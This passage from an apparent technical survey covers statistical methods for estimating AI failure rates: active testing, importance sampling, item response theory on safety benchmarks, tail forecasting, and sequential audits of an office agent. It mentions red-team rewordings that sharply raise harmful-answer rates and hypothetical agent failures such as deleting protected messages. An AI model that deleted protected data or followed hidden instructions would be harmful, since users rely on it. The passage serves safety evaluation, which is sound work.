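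Berrada and colleagues tested versions of Llama 2 and Gemma 3 on text-classification tasks such as judging the sentiment of a sentence. To save computation, they gave the surrogate a few labeled examples in its prompt and never retrained it. Active testing typically reduced the estimation error by 25% to 50% compared with random selection. A 7-billion-parameter surrogate worked even for a target model ten times its size. The method did badly on one combination of model and dataset, and the researchers traced this to many wrong labels.

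Their uncertainty estimates were less reliable. Nominal 95% intervals for the size of the estimation error contained the true value 88% of the time. The researchers used a bootstrap that treats the weighted losses as independent, although they aren't.

LURE can also do no better than uniform sampling, as *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports for models that wrote out full answers. The surrogate was often confident on items where the target was uncertain. The program rarely picked those items, so each one it did pick received a very large weight.

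Liu and colleagues instead divided the questions into five groups according to how much the surrogate's repeated answers differed in meaning. They sampled uniformly within each group, taking more questions from groups with more variable results. Across four benchmarks, this method needed an average of 22.9% fewer labels than uniform sampling to reach the same precision.

Grouping suits the office agent. The company could run all 50 promising scenarios and a random 250 of the other 950, then weight each group's failure rate by the group's size. The standard error would be about 0.7 percentage points, compared with 0.9 if it drew 300 different scenarios uniformly from the whole bank. No scenario would get an extreme weight, and the evaluator would only need to record the groups and the number of scenarios drawn from each.

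### Using predictions for every item

Many companies have results from earlier models on the same bank, and these can make selection much more efficient. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, use such a history to predict the new model's result on every item, and update the predictions after each answer. Let $z_j$ be the true result on item $j$, $\hat p_j$ the current prediction and $q_t(j)$ the probability of drawing item $j$ in round $t$. If the program draws item $I$, that round's estimate is

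$$\phi_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \hat p_j + \frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac{z_I - \hat p_I}{q_t(I)}$$

The first term is the average prediction for the whole bank, and the second uses the new result to correct it. The final estimate is the average of $\phi_t$ over all rounds. It is unbiased because the second term, averaged over the items that the program might have drawn, equals the gap between the true average and the average prediction. Each item's correction appears with probability $q_t(j)$, which cancels the $q_t(j)$ in the denominator. Bad predictions therefore make the interval wider but don't bias the estimate.

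The program is more likely to pick items whose result is uncertain and items that would reveal most about the new model. It also draws some items uniformly from the whole bank (5% of draws was a good default), so every item keeps at least 5% of the probability it would have under equal sampling. This limits how large the weights can become.

Wu and colleagues used the records of 4,400 models on about 21,500 questions, with the older half as history and the newer half as test cases. With complete histories, the method matched the precision of uniform sampling with a quarter to a fifth as many questions. On one set, 1,500 questions gave the same precision as about 7,500 sampled uniformly. The 95% intervals contained the true score close to 95% of the time, with a shortfall of less than one percentage point at the smallest budgets. When the method had no history for a benchmark and borrowed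 patterns from another, the gain was at most 1.32-fold. A newly written bank of safety questions would also have no history.

The guarantee covers only the score on this bank, with one fixed result per item, so it doesn't extend to requests outside the bank. It also requires the evaluator to set the budget in advance. The intervals rely on a normal approximation, which I would not trust for a bank where the agent fails on only a few scenarios.

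### Item response theory

Psychologists have long shortened exams by choosing each question according to the previous answers. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, brought this approach to six safety benchmarks. *Item response theory* assumes that each model $m$ has a single level of ability $\theta_m$, here its tendency to respond safely. The probability that it responds safely to item $j$ is

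$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_m - b_j)}}$$

where $b_j$ is the item's difficulty and $a_j$ measures how sharply it separates safer models from less safe ones. The researchers estimated these values from the records of other models. The adaptive test then repeatedly picks the item with the highest *Fisher information*, $a_j^2P(1-P)$, and updates the estimate of $\theta_m$.

The main measure was how closely the short test reproduced the full benchmark's ranking of ten held-out models, averaged over 70 to 100 random splits. The target was a rank correlation of 0.90. On AIR-Bench 2024, six of the 5,694 items were enough, a reduction of 99.9%. On three other benchmarks, the reduction was 80% to 95%. On HarmBench, the adaptive test reached the target with 17 of the 400 items, but random selection did equally well. On SafetyBench, the adaptive test hadn't reached the target after 3,000 items,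 while random selection needed about 556.

A good ranking doesn't give a valid failure rate. Correcting the results with selection probabilities is impossible here because the program always picks the most informative item, so every other item has a probability of zero. The estimate of ability depends entirely on the fitted statistical model, so the company has to trust that one number describes an AI model's safety. Spagliardi and colleagues acknowledge that it may not, since an AI model can reliably refuse harmful requests and still follow instructions hidden in its data.

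The selection rule also tends to miss unexpected failures because it skips scenarios the agent is expected to pass. For an agent with an ability of 1 and scenarios with $a_j = 2$, a scenario of difficulty 1 has an information value of 1, while one of difficulty −2, which the agent should handle safely 99.8% of the time, has a value of about 0.01. If every earlier agent refused to delete protected messages, the test will probably never check whether the new one refuses, and an update that broke this behavior would go unnoticed. Item response theory is useful for ranking many similar models with few scenarios, but a release decision needs a test that keeps checking the easy cases.

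### Adaptive selection and early stopping together

An evaluator who chooses scenarios adaptively and also wants to stop early needs a confidence sequence that accounts for the selection. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, build one from the round-by-round estimate of Wu and colleagues. For each candidate rate $r$, a gambler's money is multiplied in each round by

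$$1 + \lambda_t(\phi_t - r)$$

where $\lambda_t$ is the size of the bet, fixed before the draw. If $r$ is the true rate, $\phi_t - r$ is zero on average and the bet is fair. Ville's inequality then applies as before, and the rates whose gambler hasn't reached $20 form the interval.

An item with a tiny selection probability can make $\phi_t$ extreme, so bets must be kept small enough that the gambler can never lose more than they have. For a candidate rate of 4%, the largest safe bet that the true rate is higher is 0.96 under uniform sampling. If some items are only 5% as likely to be chosen as under uniform sampling, the largest safe bet drops to 0.05, and the gambler's money grows more slowly.

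Hsu and Shekhar tried a second construction, based on likelihood ratios, which is less sensitive to small selection probabilities but more sensitive to bad predictions. In simulations with 500 questions, no selection rule was best in every setting, and uniform sampling was often competitive with the adaptive rules. Coverage was consistent with 95%, but the check for known probabilities used only 50 runs per setting. They warn that their implementation, which checks a grid of candidate rates, is not valid in general.

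*CELEUS* (2026) reports larger gains from a related method that samples without replacement and uses a surrogate's predictions. The method reached its target precision with 54% to 62% fewer evaluated items than the comparison methods, and its guarantee holds at any stopping time. The two papers tested different methods on different data, so the difference between their results doesn't establish how much adaptive selection saves. Uniform sampling with a confidence sequence is a sensible starting point for a new item bank.

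*CELEUS* also shows how to widen the interval to cover the population from which the bank was drawn, provided the bank is a random sample of it. With 1,000 scenarios in the bank and half of the 5% error allowance reserved for this step, the method adds 4.7 percentage points on each side. Even if the company runs every scenario, this addition doesn't shrink, so the method can't support a claim that the failure rate in the wider population is below 1% with a bank that small.

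When the company knows the mix of requests it cares about, it may not need weights. Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, recommends drawing scenarios in those proportions as the baseline for judging more elaborate methods. Building the overall interval from separate guarantees for each kind of request makes it wider. In Hait's simplest case, with ten equally common kinds, it becomes at least 3.2 times as wide.

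### Missing or zero selection probabilities

The weighted corrections in this section all fail if nobody recorded the selection probabilities. In the bank of 1,000, a failure adds 1.7 percentage points to an estimate from 300 draws if its scenario was off the promising list when drawn, but only 0.02 points if it was on the list. When the list changes after every result, the evaluator can't tell afterwards which figure applies. The evaluator may be able to reconstruct the probabilities by rerunning the program on the saved results, if the exact version survives. Estimating them from how often each scenario came up won't work, because most scenarios come up once or never.

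Scenarios that the program could never choose cause a different error. Suppose the auditor drops 200 calendar scenarios after a few early successes, and the agent would have failed on ten of them. Those ten failures make up one percentage point of the bank's failure rate, so the weighted estimate will be one point too low on average, however many rollouts follow. The auditor can't detect this error from the results, and the confidence sequence will narrow around the wrong number.

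The company can still make a valid claim about the 800 scenarios that remained eligible. If it wants to cover the whole bank without further testing, it must allow for anywhere from 0 to 200 failures among the calendar scenarios, which can raise the upper limit by as much as 20 percentage points. Testing a random sample of them is much better than accepting that increase. Better still, the program can give every scenario at least a small probability of selection from the start, although some results will then carry large weights.

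An auditor who invents scenarios freely has no selection probabilities to record. Zhou and colleagues also use e-values in this case, but to test a different kind of claim.

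## Estimating rare deployment failures from deliberately hard scenarios

The weights that correct a failure rate on a fixed bank of scenarios can also turn the results of a deliberately hard test into an estimate of how often the target fails in use. The company needs to know how common each kind of scenario is among real requests. It can then run more tests where failures are likely and still report the failure rate in deployment.

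Suppose 1% of the office agent's real requests are hard, for example because two managers have given conflicting instructions. The agent fails on 5% of the hard requests and 0.01% of the ordinary ones. Its true failure rate is

$$0.01 \times 0.05 + 0.99 \times 0.0001 \approx 0.0006$$

or 0.06%. The company knows the 1% share but not the failure rates, so it tests 1,000 requests of each kind. Typically, about 50 of the hard requests fail and none of the ordinary ones do. The raw failure rate is 2.5%, about 40 times too high. Weighting each group by its share of real requests gives $0.01 \times 5\% + 0.99 \times 0\% = 0.05\%$, which is close to the truth.

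However, a single failure on an ordinary request nearly triples the corrected estimate, to 0.15%, and there is a 10% chance that at least one such request fails. Over many repetitions, the estimates average 0.06%, but most are slightly too low and a few are far too high.

A careful upper limit is also much higher than the estimate. If the company splits its 5% error allowance equally between the two groups, the results are compatible with failure rates of up to 6.5% on hard requests and 0.37% on ordinary ones. Together these give an upper limit of 0.43% on the deployment failure rate. About 85% of that limit comes from the ordinary requests, so testing more hard ones would barely lower it.

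### The weights and their variance

Statisticians call this correction *importance sampling*. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of scenario $x$ in deployment, $q(x)$ its probability in the test, and $f(x)$ the probability that the target fails in it. The deployment failure rate is $\mu = \sum_x p(x)f(x)$. The evaluator draws $n$ scenarios from $q$, records $Y_i = 1$ for a failure and 0 otherwise, and calculates

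$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(X_i)\,Y_i, \qquad w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

Here $w(x)$ is the *importance weight*. If half the rollouts in the example go to each group, a hard request has a weight of $0.01/0.5 = 0.02$ and an ordinary one has a weight of $0.99/0.5 = 1.98$. One failure on an ordinary request therefore counts as much as 99 failures on hard ones.

The estimate is unbiased because the test probabilities cancel:

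$$\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,f(x) = \sum_x p(x)f(x) = \mu$$

They cancel only where $q(x)$ is above zero, so the test must have some chance of including every deployment scenario in which the target can fail. Leaving out scenarios that never cause a failure does no harm, but an evaluator can seldom be sure which ones those are.

The choice of $q$, which statisticians call the *proposal*, determines how noisy the estimate is. Since $Y_i^2 = Y_i$, the variance is

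$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_x \frac{p(x)^2 f(x)}{q(x)} - \mu^2\right)$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum can't be smaller than $\left(\sum_x p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}\right)^2$. It reaches that minimum when

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$$

The evaluator should oversample scenarios in proportion to the square root of their failure probability. Hard requests in the example fail 500 times as often as ordinary ones, so the evaluator should oversample them by a factor of about 22, the square root of 500, which gives them 18% of the rollouts.

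| Share of 2,000 rollouts spent on hard requests | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1% (random sampling from deployment) | 0.055 |
| 18% (the best proposal) | 0.027 |
| 50% | 0.032 |
| 83% | 0.055 |
| 99% | 0.22 |

Hard requests account for 83% of the agent's failures, but an evaluator who gives them 83% of the rollouts gets no more precise an estimate than one who samples at random from deployment. In general, the variance equals that of random sampling whenever the sampling probability $q(x)$ is proportional to $p(x)f(x)$, the request's probability in deployment times its failure rate. Giving hard requests an even larger share makes the estimate less precise. An auditor who wants to find failures has good reason to spend 99% of the budget on hard requests, but here that makes the standard error four times as large as under random sampling.

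### A failure predictor learned from weaker agents

The best proposal depends on $f$, which the evaluator doesn't know. In the study that introduced this approach for trained agents, Uesato and colleagues estimated a failure rate by replacing $f$ with their predictor, which had learned from earlier versions of the same agent.

1. Draw a starting condition $X$ from the true distribution.
2. Keep it with probability $\sqrt{f(X)}$, where $f(X)$ is now the predicted chance of failure. Otherwise discard it and draw again.
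3. Run the agent from the condition, and count any failure as $1/\sqrt{f(X)}$ failures.
4. After $T$ runs, divide the total by $T$ and multiply it by the average of $\sqrt{f}$ over a large number of fresh draws from the true distribution.

A pose with a predicted failure chance of 25% has a 50% chance of being selected, and a failure from it counts as two. A pose with a predicted failure chance of 0.01% has a 1% chance of being selected, and a failure from it counts as 100. Only step 3 requires running the agent, so it is practical to discard a great many draws.

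The predictor only has to distinguish more dangerous conditions from less dangerous ones, because if it halved every probability, the changes in steps 3 and 4 would cancel. It can learn this distinction from a clumsy agent that falls in similar ways. As long as no prediction is zero, errors in the predictor make the estimate noisier but don't bias it. Uesato and colleagues also let the evaluator replace the square root with another power. A smaller power may work better if the predictor underestimates the danger.

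To have a 95% chance of estimating the true failure rate within a factor of three, the predictor-guided method needed 750 episodes in the driving simulator, while random testing needed 11,000, a 14-fold difference. For the humanoid, the two methods needed 15,000 and 510,000 episodes, a 34-fold difference. The median gains in finding failures were far larger, at 198-fold for driving and 3,100-fold for the humanoid. A search can stop at the first fall of any kind, but an estimate of the rate has to include every common way of falling, in the right proportions.

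The method also helped choose between agents. Of 50 versions of the humanoid, 36 never fell during random testing, so the test could not rank those 36. Selecting by the predictor-guided estimates gave a version more than three times as reliable as the one chosen after random testing.

If the predictor rates a dangerous pose as safe, the agent will rarely start from it, and the estimate will usually be too low. Uesato and colleagues could rule out a large error of this kind because they had run 5 million random driving episodes and 20 million random humanoid episodes for comparison. Few evaluators can run that many. For the humanoid, they also built the predictor to give higher failure probabilities to poses unlike any in its training data. They suggest running random testing in parallel and using its result if it finds several failures, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

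As with a fixed bank, drawing some scenarios from the deployment distribution limits how large the weights can get. If 20% of scenarios are drawn this way, no weight can exceed 1/0.2 = 5.

### Rare outputs of a language model

Importance sampling requires the ratio of two probabilities, which a developer can calculate exactly for a language model's outputs because the model assigns a probability to each word as it writes. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) uses this ratio to estimate how often a model's random word choices lead to a specified event when the prompt stays the same. The researchers sample outputs from a modified copy of the model that produces the event more often, then weight each output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy.

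Let $r$ be the share of the copy's outputs that show the event. The variance from $N$ outputs is

$$\frac{\mu^2}{N}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2}{r}\right]$$

The first term is large when the event is still rare under the copy. In the second, $\chi^2$ measures how far the copy distorts the relative frequencies of the ways the event can happen. If the copy produced the event half the time without distortion, 100 outputs would give a standard error of 10% of the true probability. Ordinary sampling would need about 100 billion outputs to match that for a one-in-a-billion event.

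The distortion is harder to control. Suppose an event can happen in two ways, and under the original model the second is nine times as common as the first. The copy produces the first in half of its outputs and the second in one output in a million. A sample of 1,000 outputs will almost certainly contain only the first way, so the weights will look stable and the estimate will be about a tenth of the true value. About once in 1,000 repetitions, the second way will turn up and make the estimate roughly 900 times the true value. The estimator is unbiased because these rare overestimates balance the usual underestimates.

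Yang and colleagues call this problem *under-coverage*. They adjust the copy using the variation in the observed weights, but they point out that low variation doesn't prove the estimate is accurate, because the sample may have missed some routes to the event. To judge a method, they report how many orders of magnitude separate the estimate from the true value in the worst 5% of repetitions. They avoid using average squared error because a few hundred repetitions may miss the extreme overestimates that dominate it.

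Checking accuracy required events with reliable reference probabilities. In most of the 319 test events, a particular *token* (a word or piece of a word) appears within an output of 10 to 50 tokens. The original model gives that token a probability at every step, even if it never chooses it, so ordinary outputs are enough to work out the reference probability.

The tests on GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) covered 60 events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in ten million. With 128 outputs per estimate, 95% of the estimates for a typical event were within a factor of about 15 of the reference value. For ten of these events, the method needed about 1,100 50-token outputs to get within a factor of ten, compared with 92 million for ordinary sampling. Including the computation used to prepare the modified copy, the method required about 950 times less computation than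 ordinary sampling.

The advantage was smaller for more complicated events. When three specified tokens had to appear in any order, the method reduced the number of outputs needed by a factor of at most 196 compared with ordinary sampling. For fairly common events, preparing the copy took more computation than it saved. Ordinary sampling needed about one-sixtieth as much computation to estimate one event with a probability of 0.26%. The larger of the two models had only 2.6 billion parameters. No test involved a realistic failure, such as an agent deleting important data, and nobody has a reference probability for such failures.

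Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied more realistic events in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, but their reference values were less certain. They used a model judge to decide whether answers to 313 harmful requests were themselves harmful. For probabilities of around one in 10,000, their importance-sampling estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer outputs. The approach needs access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators seldom have.

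In principle, the method extends to conversations with an adaptive auditor. Angell and colleagues give a formula in which only the target's turns affect the weight, because the simulated user follows the same rules whichever model is answering. However, the ratios for the turns multiply, so long conversations can produce very uneven weights. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid using a modified copy by sampling only from the original model and periodically shifting effort toward unfinished outputs that seem likely to lead to the event.

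### When nobody knows how common a scenario is

All these methods estimate how often a model fails on a given prompt. A deployment failure rate also depends on how often each prompt occurs. When the auditor is built on a language model, the evaluator usually knows neither of the two probabilities in the importance weight. The evaluator can't calculate how likely the auditor was to invent a scenario, for the reasons given earlier. The evaluator also can't count how often a particular scenario occurs in deployment, because even a company with years of email logs will probably never see the same long message twice.

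A company with logs can avoid the problem by taking its scenarios from them. The procedure of Uesato and colleagues needs only random draws from deployment and a predictor to decide which of them to keep, not the value of $p(x)$. The company could draw logged requests at random, have a model that takes little compute rate how risky each one looks, keep the risky ones more often and run the office agent on those it keeps. Williams and colleagues suggest extending their own method to rare failures in a similar way, by skewing the sample toward misbehavior and correcting for the resulting bias.

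Such a test can't select kinds of requests that are too rare to appear in the logs. Logs from the old agent also contain few requests that depend on the new agent's abilities. Usage changes over time too, so Williams and colleagues suggest using the most recent traffic. In their data, the frequency of a typical behavior varied more while one model was in use than from one model to the next, although changes to system prompts may explain some of this.

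OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't see real conversations, because those are private. Williams and colleagues tested a public substitute, WildChat, which contains conversations that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. They had each of three GPT-5 models answer 100,000 of these conversations. The predicted misbehavior rates were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent ChatGPT traffic. That is surprisingly good for such old data, but the test covered only chat, and nobody has shown that a public dataset works as well for office agents.

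If the company can't draw scenarios from logs, it can divide real requests into groups, or *strata*, and measure each group's share of the total. The auditor then writes scenarios for every group, and the company weights each group's failure rate by that share, as in the example that opened this section. This requires much less information than assigning a probability to every scenario, but the result depends on several assumptions.

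- **The shares are accurate.** If 20 of 2,000 logged requests turn out to be hard, the 95% interval for their share is 0.6% to 1.5%. With a failure rate of 5%, hard requests could then contribute anywhere from 0.03 to 0.08 percentage points.
- **Logged requests and test scenarios fall into groups by the same rule.** Suppose a classifier recognizes every hard request but also labels 2% of the ordinary ones as hard. The share will appear to be 3% instead of 1%, which triples the estimated contribution.
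- **Scenarios within a group are typical of it.** If the auditor's simulated managers are more insistent than real ones, the agent might fail on 40% of the "hard" scenarios but only 5% of real hard requests. The estimate would then be eight times too high.
- **The groups cover everything.** A kind of request that the auditor never writes contributes nothing to the estimate, however dangerous it is.

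The third assumption is probably the hardest to satisfy. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of their harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request, the most effective rewording raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B from about one in 8 million to 28%. Two scenarios that any person would put in the same group can therefore have very different risks, so a group's estimated failure rate depends on how closely the scenarios' wording matches that of real users. It helps to model the wording on logged requests and to run some logged requests from each group as a check.

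When the company can only guess what share of use consists of hard requests, it should report the estimate for a range of shares. If hard requests make up between 0.5% and 3% of use, a 5% failure rate on them adds between 0.025 and 0.15 percentage points to the overall failure rate. A single figure with an ordinary confidence interval would hide this uncertainty, because the interval accounts only for chance variation in the test.

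Another response is to estimate failure rates on an artificial distribution of prompts that everyone can reproduce, rather than on deployment prompts. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) generates prompts by converting random numbers into sequences of tokens from a separate language model's vocabulary. It then searches in stages for extremely long or repetitive answers. Each stage keeps the prompts with the most severe results and generates similar ones. The estimated probability of a severe answer is the product of the shares that pass each stage. For example, if two stages each keep a tenth of the prompts, and 30% of the prompts in the last stage produce answers that exceed the limit, the estimate is $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.3\%$.

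This method needs no access to the target's internals and can produce an estimate from as few as 200 evaluations. It does need a graded measure of severity, because a pass-or-fail result doesn't show which prompts came close to causing a failure. Eshra and colleagues describe their probabilities as reference measures that don't estimate how common the behavior is in deployment. The probabilities changed substantially when a different model generated the prompts. They are useful for comparing models under the same conditions, but a company can't convert them into failures per thousand office requests.

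### Forecasting from near-failures

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates from an ordinary random sample that may contain no failures, whereas importance sampling works by producing many. For each query, the paper measures the *elicitation probability*, the chance that a randomly sampled answer shows the unwanted behavior. This probability may be one in a thousand even for a query that produced a safe answer. The paper uses the highest values in the sample to estimate the highest value in a larger deployment.

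They convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of queries with a higher score. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores approximately satisfy

$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set. The score that one query in $n$ exceeds has $S = 1/n$, so the forecast is

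$$\psi_n = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}$$

which they convert back into a probability. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-4}$, and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-3}$. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3, and on the fitted line it shrinks by another quarter with each tenfold increase in queries. The forecast for the worst of 10,000 queries is therefore $10^{-2.25}$, or 0.6%, and for the worst of 100,000 it is about 2%.

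The main experiments used requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000 queries, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the actual value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

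Most of these tests measured the probability of one specified harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other wordings of the same information. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

The same approach can forecast the chance of at least one failure in a deployment, which may be high even when no single query is very risky.

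Jones and colleagues assume that the evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution and that users don't adapt to the model's answers. Real attackers do adapt, as they acknowledge. The first assumption also rules out an adaptively chosen evaluation set, so an auditor has to leave the attacks they discover out of the sample. If they add ten successful attacks to 890 random queries, the calculation will treat those attacks as the ten worst queries in a random sample of 900, even if real users would send such a query only once in a million queries.

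Later tests of the method have had mixed results. Angell and colleagues tested it with their more accurate risk estimates for 7,725 reworded requests, using 30% as the evaluation set and the rest as the deployment. They reliably predicted the worst risk among the unseen requests. However, this test was easier because the deployment was little more than twice the size of the evaluation set, and the random split must have put rewordings of nearly all 309 original requests on both sides.

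*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* used real prompts that WildChat marks as toxic and measured the probability that a model's reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, presented as an unusually large error, a forecast from 250 prompts for 2,050 others was about 60 times too low.

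The paper divides the forecast error into three parts:

$$\text{forecast} - \text{actual} \approx T + C - G$$

$T$ is noise from the particular evaluation set, and with the usual settings it tends to make forecasts slightly too high. $C$ comes from curvature in the highest scores, which may not follow a straight line, and it can have either sign. $G$ is positive when deployment contains a rare, dangerous kind of input that the evaluation set lacks, which makes the forecast too low. In one constructed test, adversarial prompts made up 0.32% of the total. A random evaluation set of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment of 891 prompts has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If scores on common inputs carry no information about the rare ones, no method of extrapolation can correct this error.

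That may be why the original forecasts did better. Jones and colleagues generated all their queries about a given substance from the same instruction, so the queries were probably more alike than toxic messages from many users. Requests to an office agent are likely to be at least as varied as those messages.

For the office agent, an alarming forecast is therefore more informative than a reassuring one. If 900 ordinary requests suggest that the worst of the next 90,000 will have a 30% chance of making the agent delete protected messages, the company has good reason to act before that happens. A forecast of one in a million could mean either that the agent is safe or that the 900 requests didn't include the kind that leads to deletions.

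## What a passed or failed audit shows when the auditor chooses freely

An auditor who invents scenarios freely and stops at will cannot calculate a failure rate from the results. Zhou and colleagues show that such an audit can still prove that the model has a failure mode or, under stricter conditions, that this auditor's search did not find one. The auditor's skill limits how informative the second result is, and someone has to measure that skill separately.

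### Two hypotheses about one audit

A *failure mode* is a group of situations that is large enough to matter and in which the target does worse than a stated threshold. In the earlier office-agent example, the minimum size $\epsilon$ was 1% of requests and the threshold $q$ was 95% proper behavior. Let $\mu(S)$ be the share of real requests in group $S$, and $V(S)$ the share of those requests that the agent handles properly.

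The *model's hypothesis* is that no failure mode exists:

$$V(S) \ge q \quad \text{for every group } S \text{ with } \mu(S) \ge \epsilon$$

The *auditor's hypothesis* is that the auditor's strategy will find a failure mode within a budget of $m$ rollouts and stay with it. If $S_t$ is the group that the auditor tests in round $t$, this means

$$\text{there is a round } \tau \le m \text{ such that } V(S_t) < q \text{ for all } t \ge \tau$$

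The agent fails the audit if the test rejects the model's hypothesis, and passes if the test rejects the auditor's hypothesis. Both hypotheses can be false at once.

| Situation | Model's hypothesis | Auditor's hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| No failure mode exists | True | False |
| A failure mode exists and the auditor will find it in time | False | True |
| A failure mode exists and the auditor will miss it | False | False |

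In the last situation, either verdict is formally correct, so a flawed agent can pass without any statistical error. But the hypotheses can't both be true, because nobody can find a failure mode that doesn't exist. The company can therefore run both tests at the 5% level, stop at the first rejection, and still have at most a 5% chance of rejecting a true hypothesis.

### Why free choice doesn't spoil evidence of failure

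The test of the model's hypothesis is a bet of the kind described earlier, in which a gambler's money is an e-process. The gambler starts with \$1 and bets that the agent fails on 20% of requests in whichever group the auditor picks next. The threshold is 5%, so each failure multiplies the money by $0.20/0.05 = 4$ and each proper response multiplies it by $0.80/0.95 \approx 0.84$.

If the model's hypothesis is true, the agent fails on at most 5% of requests in every group that the auditor is allowed to pick. The average multiplier is then at most

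$$0.05 \times 4 + 0.95 \times \frac{0.80}{0.95} = 1$$

This holds for each group separately. The auditor can use everything learned so far to choose the next group, and the gambler's bet is still fair or worse. The chance of ever reaching \$20 is therefore at most 5%, no matter when the auditor stops. Three failures in the first nine rollouts are enough to reach \$20.

A rejection shows that at least one of the tested groups is a failure mode. It may not show which one, because the three failures may have come from three different groups. It also gives very little information about the overall failure rate. If at least 1% of requests have a failure rate above 5%, the overall rate is above 5 in 10,000, but it could be 6 in 10,000 or 60%. To learn more, the company has to freeze the suspicious groups and measure each with fresh rollouts.

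### When the auditor writes the case

The argument assumes that the auditor chooses only the group of requests and then draws the case from it at random, with each request as likely as it is among real requests in that group.

Suppose requests to clear out old mail make up 2% of traffic, and the agent fails on 2% of them, which is well within the threshold. An auditor picks this group but writes the most confusing requests possible, and the agent fails on half of those. The gambler will reach \$20 after about six rollouts on average. Requests this confusing can make up at most 4% of the group, or they alone would push the group's failure rate above 2%. They are therefore at most 0.08% of all traffic, far below the minimum size of 1%. The auditor has found a real weakness, but the test has wrongly rejected the claim that no *sizable* group does badly.

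Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor who writes cases must know that the chosen group is large enough, which is plausible with good knowledge of the application, and must also produce typical members of it, which is much harder. They recommend describing such an audit in terms of the process that generated the cases. A rejection then means that the agent handles some group badly, though the group may be smaller than $\epsilon$. Without a rejection, the auditor has found no failure mode in the generator's version of the traffic, which may omit or underweight the dangerous part of the real traffic.

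A company with logs can meet the condition and still leave the auditor almost complete freedom. The auditor writes a rule that defines a group, such as "requests that mention the legal department." A program collects the matching requests, checks that they make up at least 1% of the log and draws one at random. After seeing the result, the auditor can write a new rule. Without logs, a generator can write 20 requests for each rule and a program can pick one. This stops the auditor from handpicking cases, but the generator's bias remains.

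### Better bets

As in the earlier test, a fixed bet may never lead to rejection if the true failure rate is well below the one it assumes. If the agent fails on 10% of a group's requests, a bet on 20% tends to lose money, while a bet on 10% would lead to rejection after roughly 160 rollouts. Nobody knows the true rate beforehand, so Zhou and colleagues let the gambler predict it from the results so far and bet on the prediction. Each bet remains fair because the gambler makes the prediction before seeing the next result.

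Early losses are another problem, because auditors usually need time to find a weak spot. After 40 proper responses in a row, the original dollar has shrunk to a tenth of a cent. If the auditor then finds a group with a 40% failure rate, rejection takes about 23 more rollouts.

The *changepoint* version spreads the dollar over many possible starting points. For example, the gambler might set aside one cent to start betting at each of the first 100 rollouts. After 40 proper responses, the earliest stakes are nearly worthless but the recent ones have lost little, so the bets already started are still worth about five cents in total. Rejection now takes about 13 more rollouts. However, this version is slower at the start. If the very first group has a 40% failure rate, it needs about 15 rollouts, compared with 8 for the single bet. The gambler can combine both improvements by predicting the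 failure rate and also spreading the stakes.

### What it takes to pass

No valid test can reliably declare a pass before the auditor uses up the budget. The proof compares two auditors who test the same groups until round $m$. One then switches to testing a failure mode and continues until the end, while the other never does. Their results look alike before round $m$. If a test passed the agent before that round more than 5% of the time under the second auditor, it would do the same under the first, where the hypothesis being tested is true, so it would not be valid.

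From round $m$ on, the gambler can bet that the agent meets the threshold in the groups the auditor picks, with the same kinds of bet as in the earlier test for clearing an agent. With the boldest bet, a pass requires 59 proper responses in a row, so an audit with a budget of 40 rollouts takes about 100 rollouts in total to pass. A more cautious bet on a 1% failure rate requires 73 proper responses, plus about 39 more for each failure.

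Formally, a pass shows only that at least one group tested after the budget ran out met the threshold, so the auditor was not testing failure modes the whole time. An auditor who tried only routine calendar requests would easily get a pass.

A pass supports the conclusion that the agent has no failure mode anywhere only if the auditor's strategy is *asymptotically consistent*, meaning that whenever a failure mode exists, the performance of the groups the auditor selects settles below the threshold in the long run. Zhou and colleagues prove that with such an auditor, the two hypotheses become exact opposites as the budget grows without limit. One consistent strategy is to draw requests at random and train a predictor of failures on the results. More efficient strategies come from research on bandit problems, in which a gambler looks for the best-paying of many slot machines. Experts can supply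 good first guesses, and a data-driven method running alongside them can provide the consistency.

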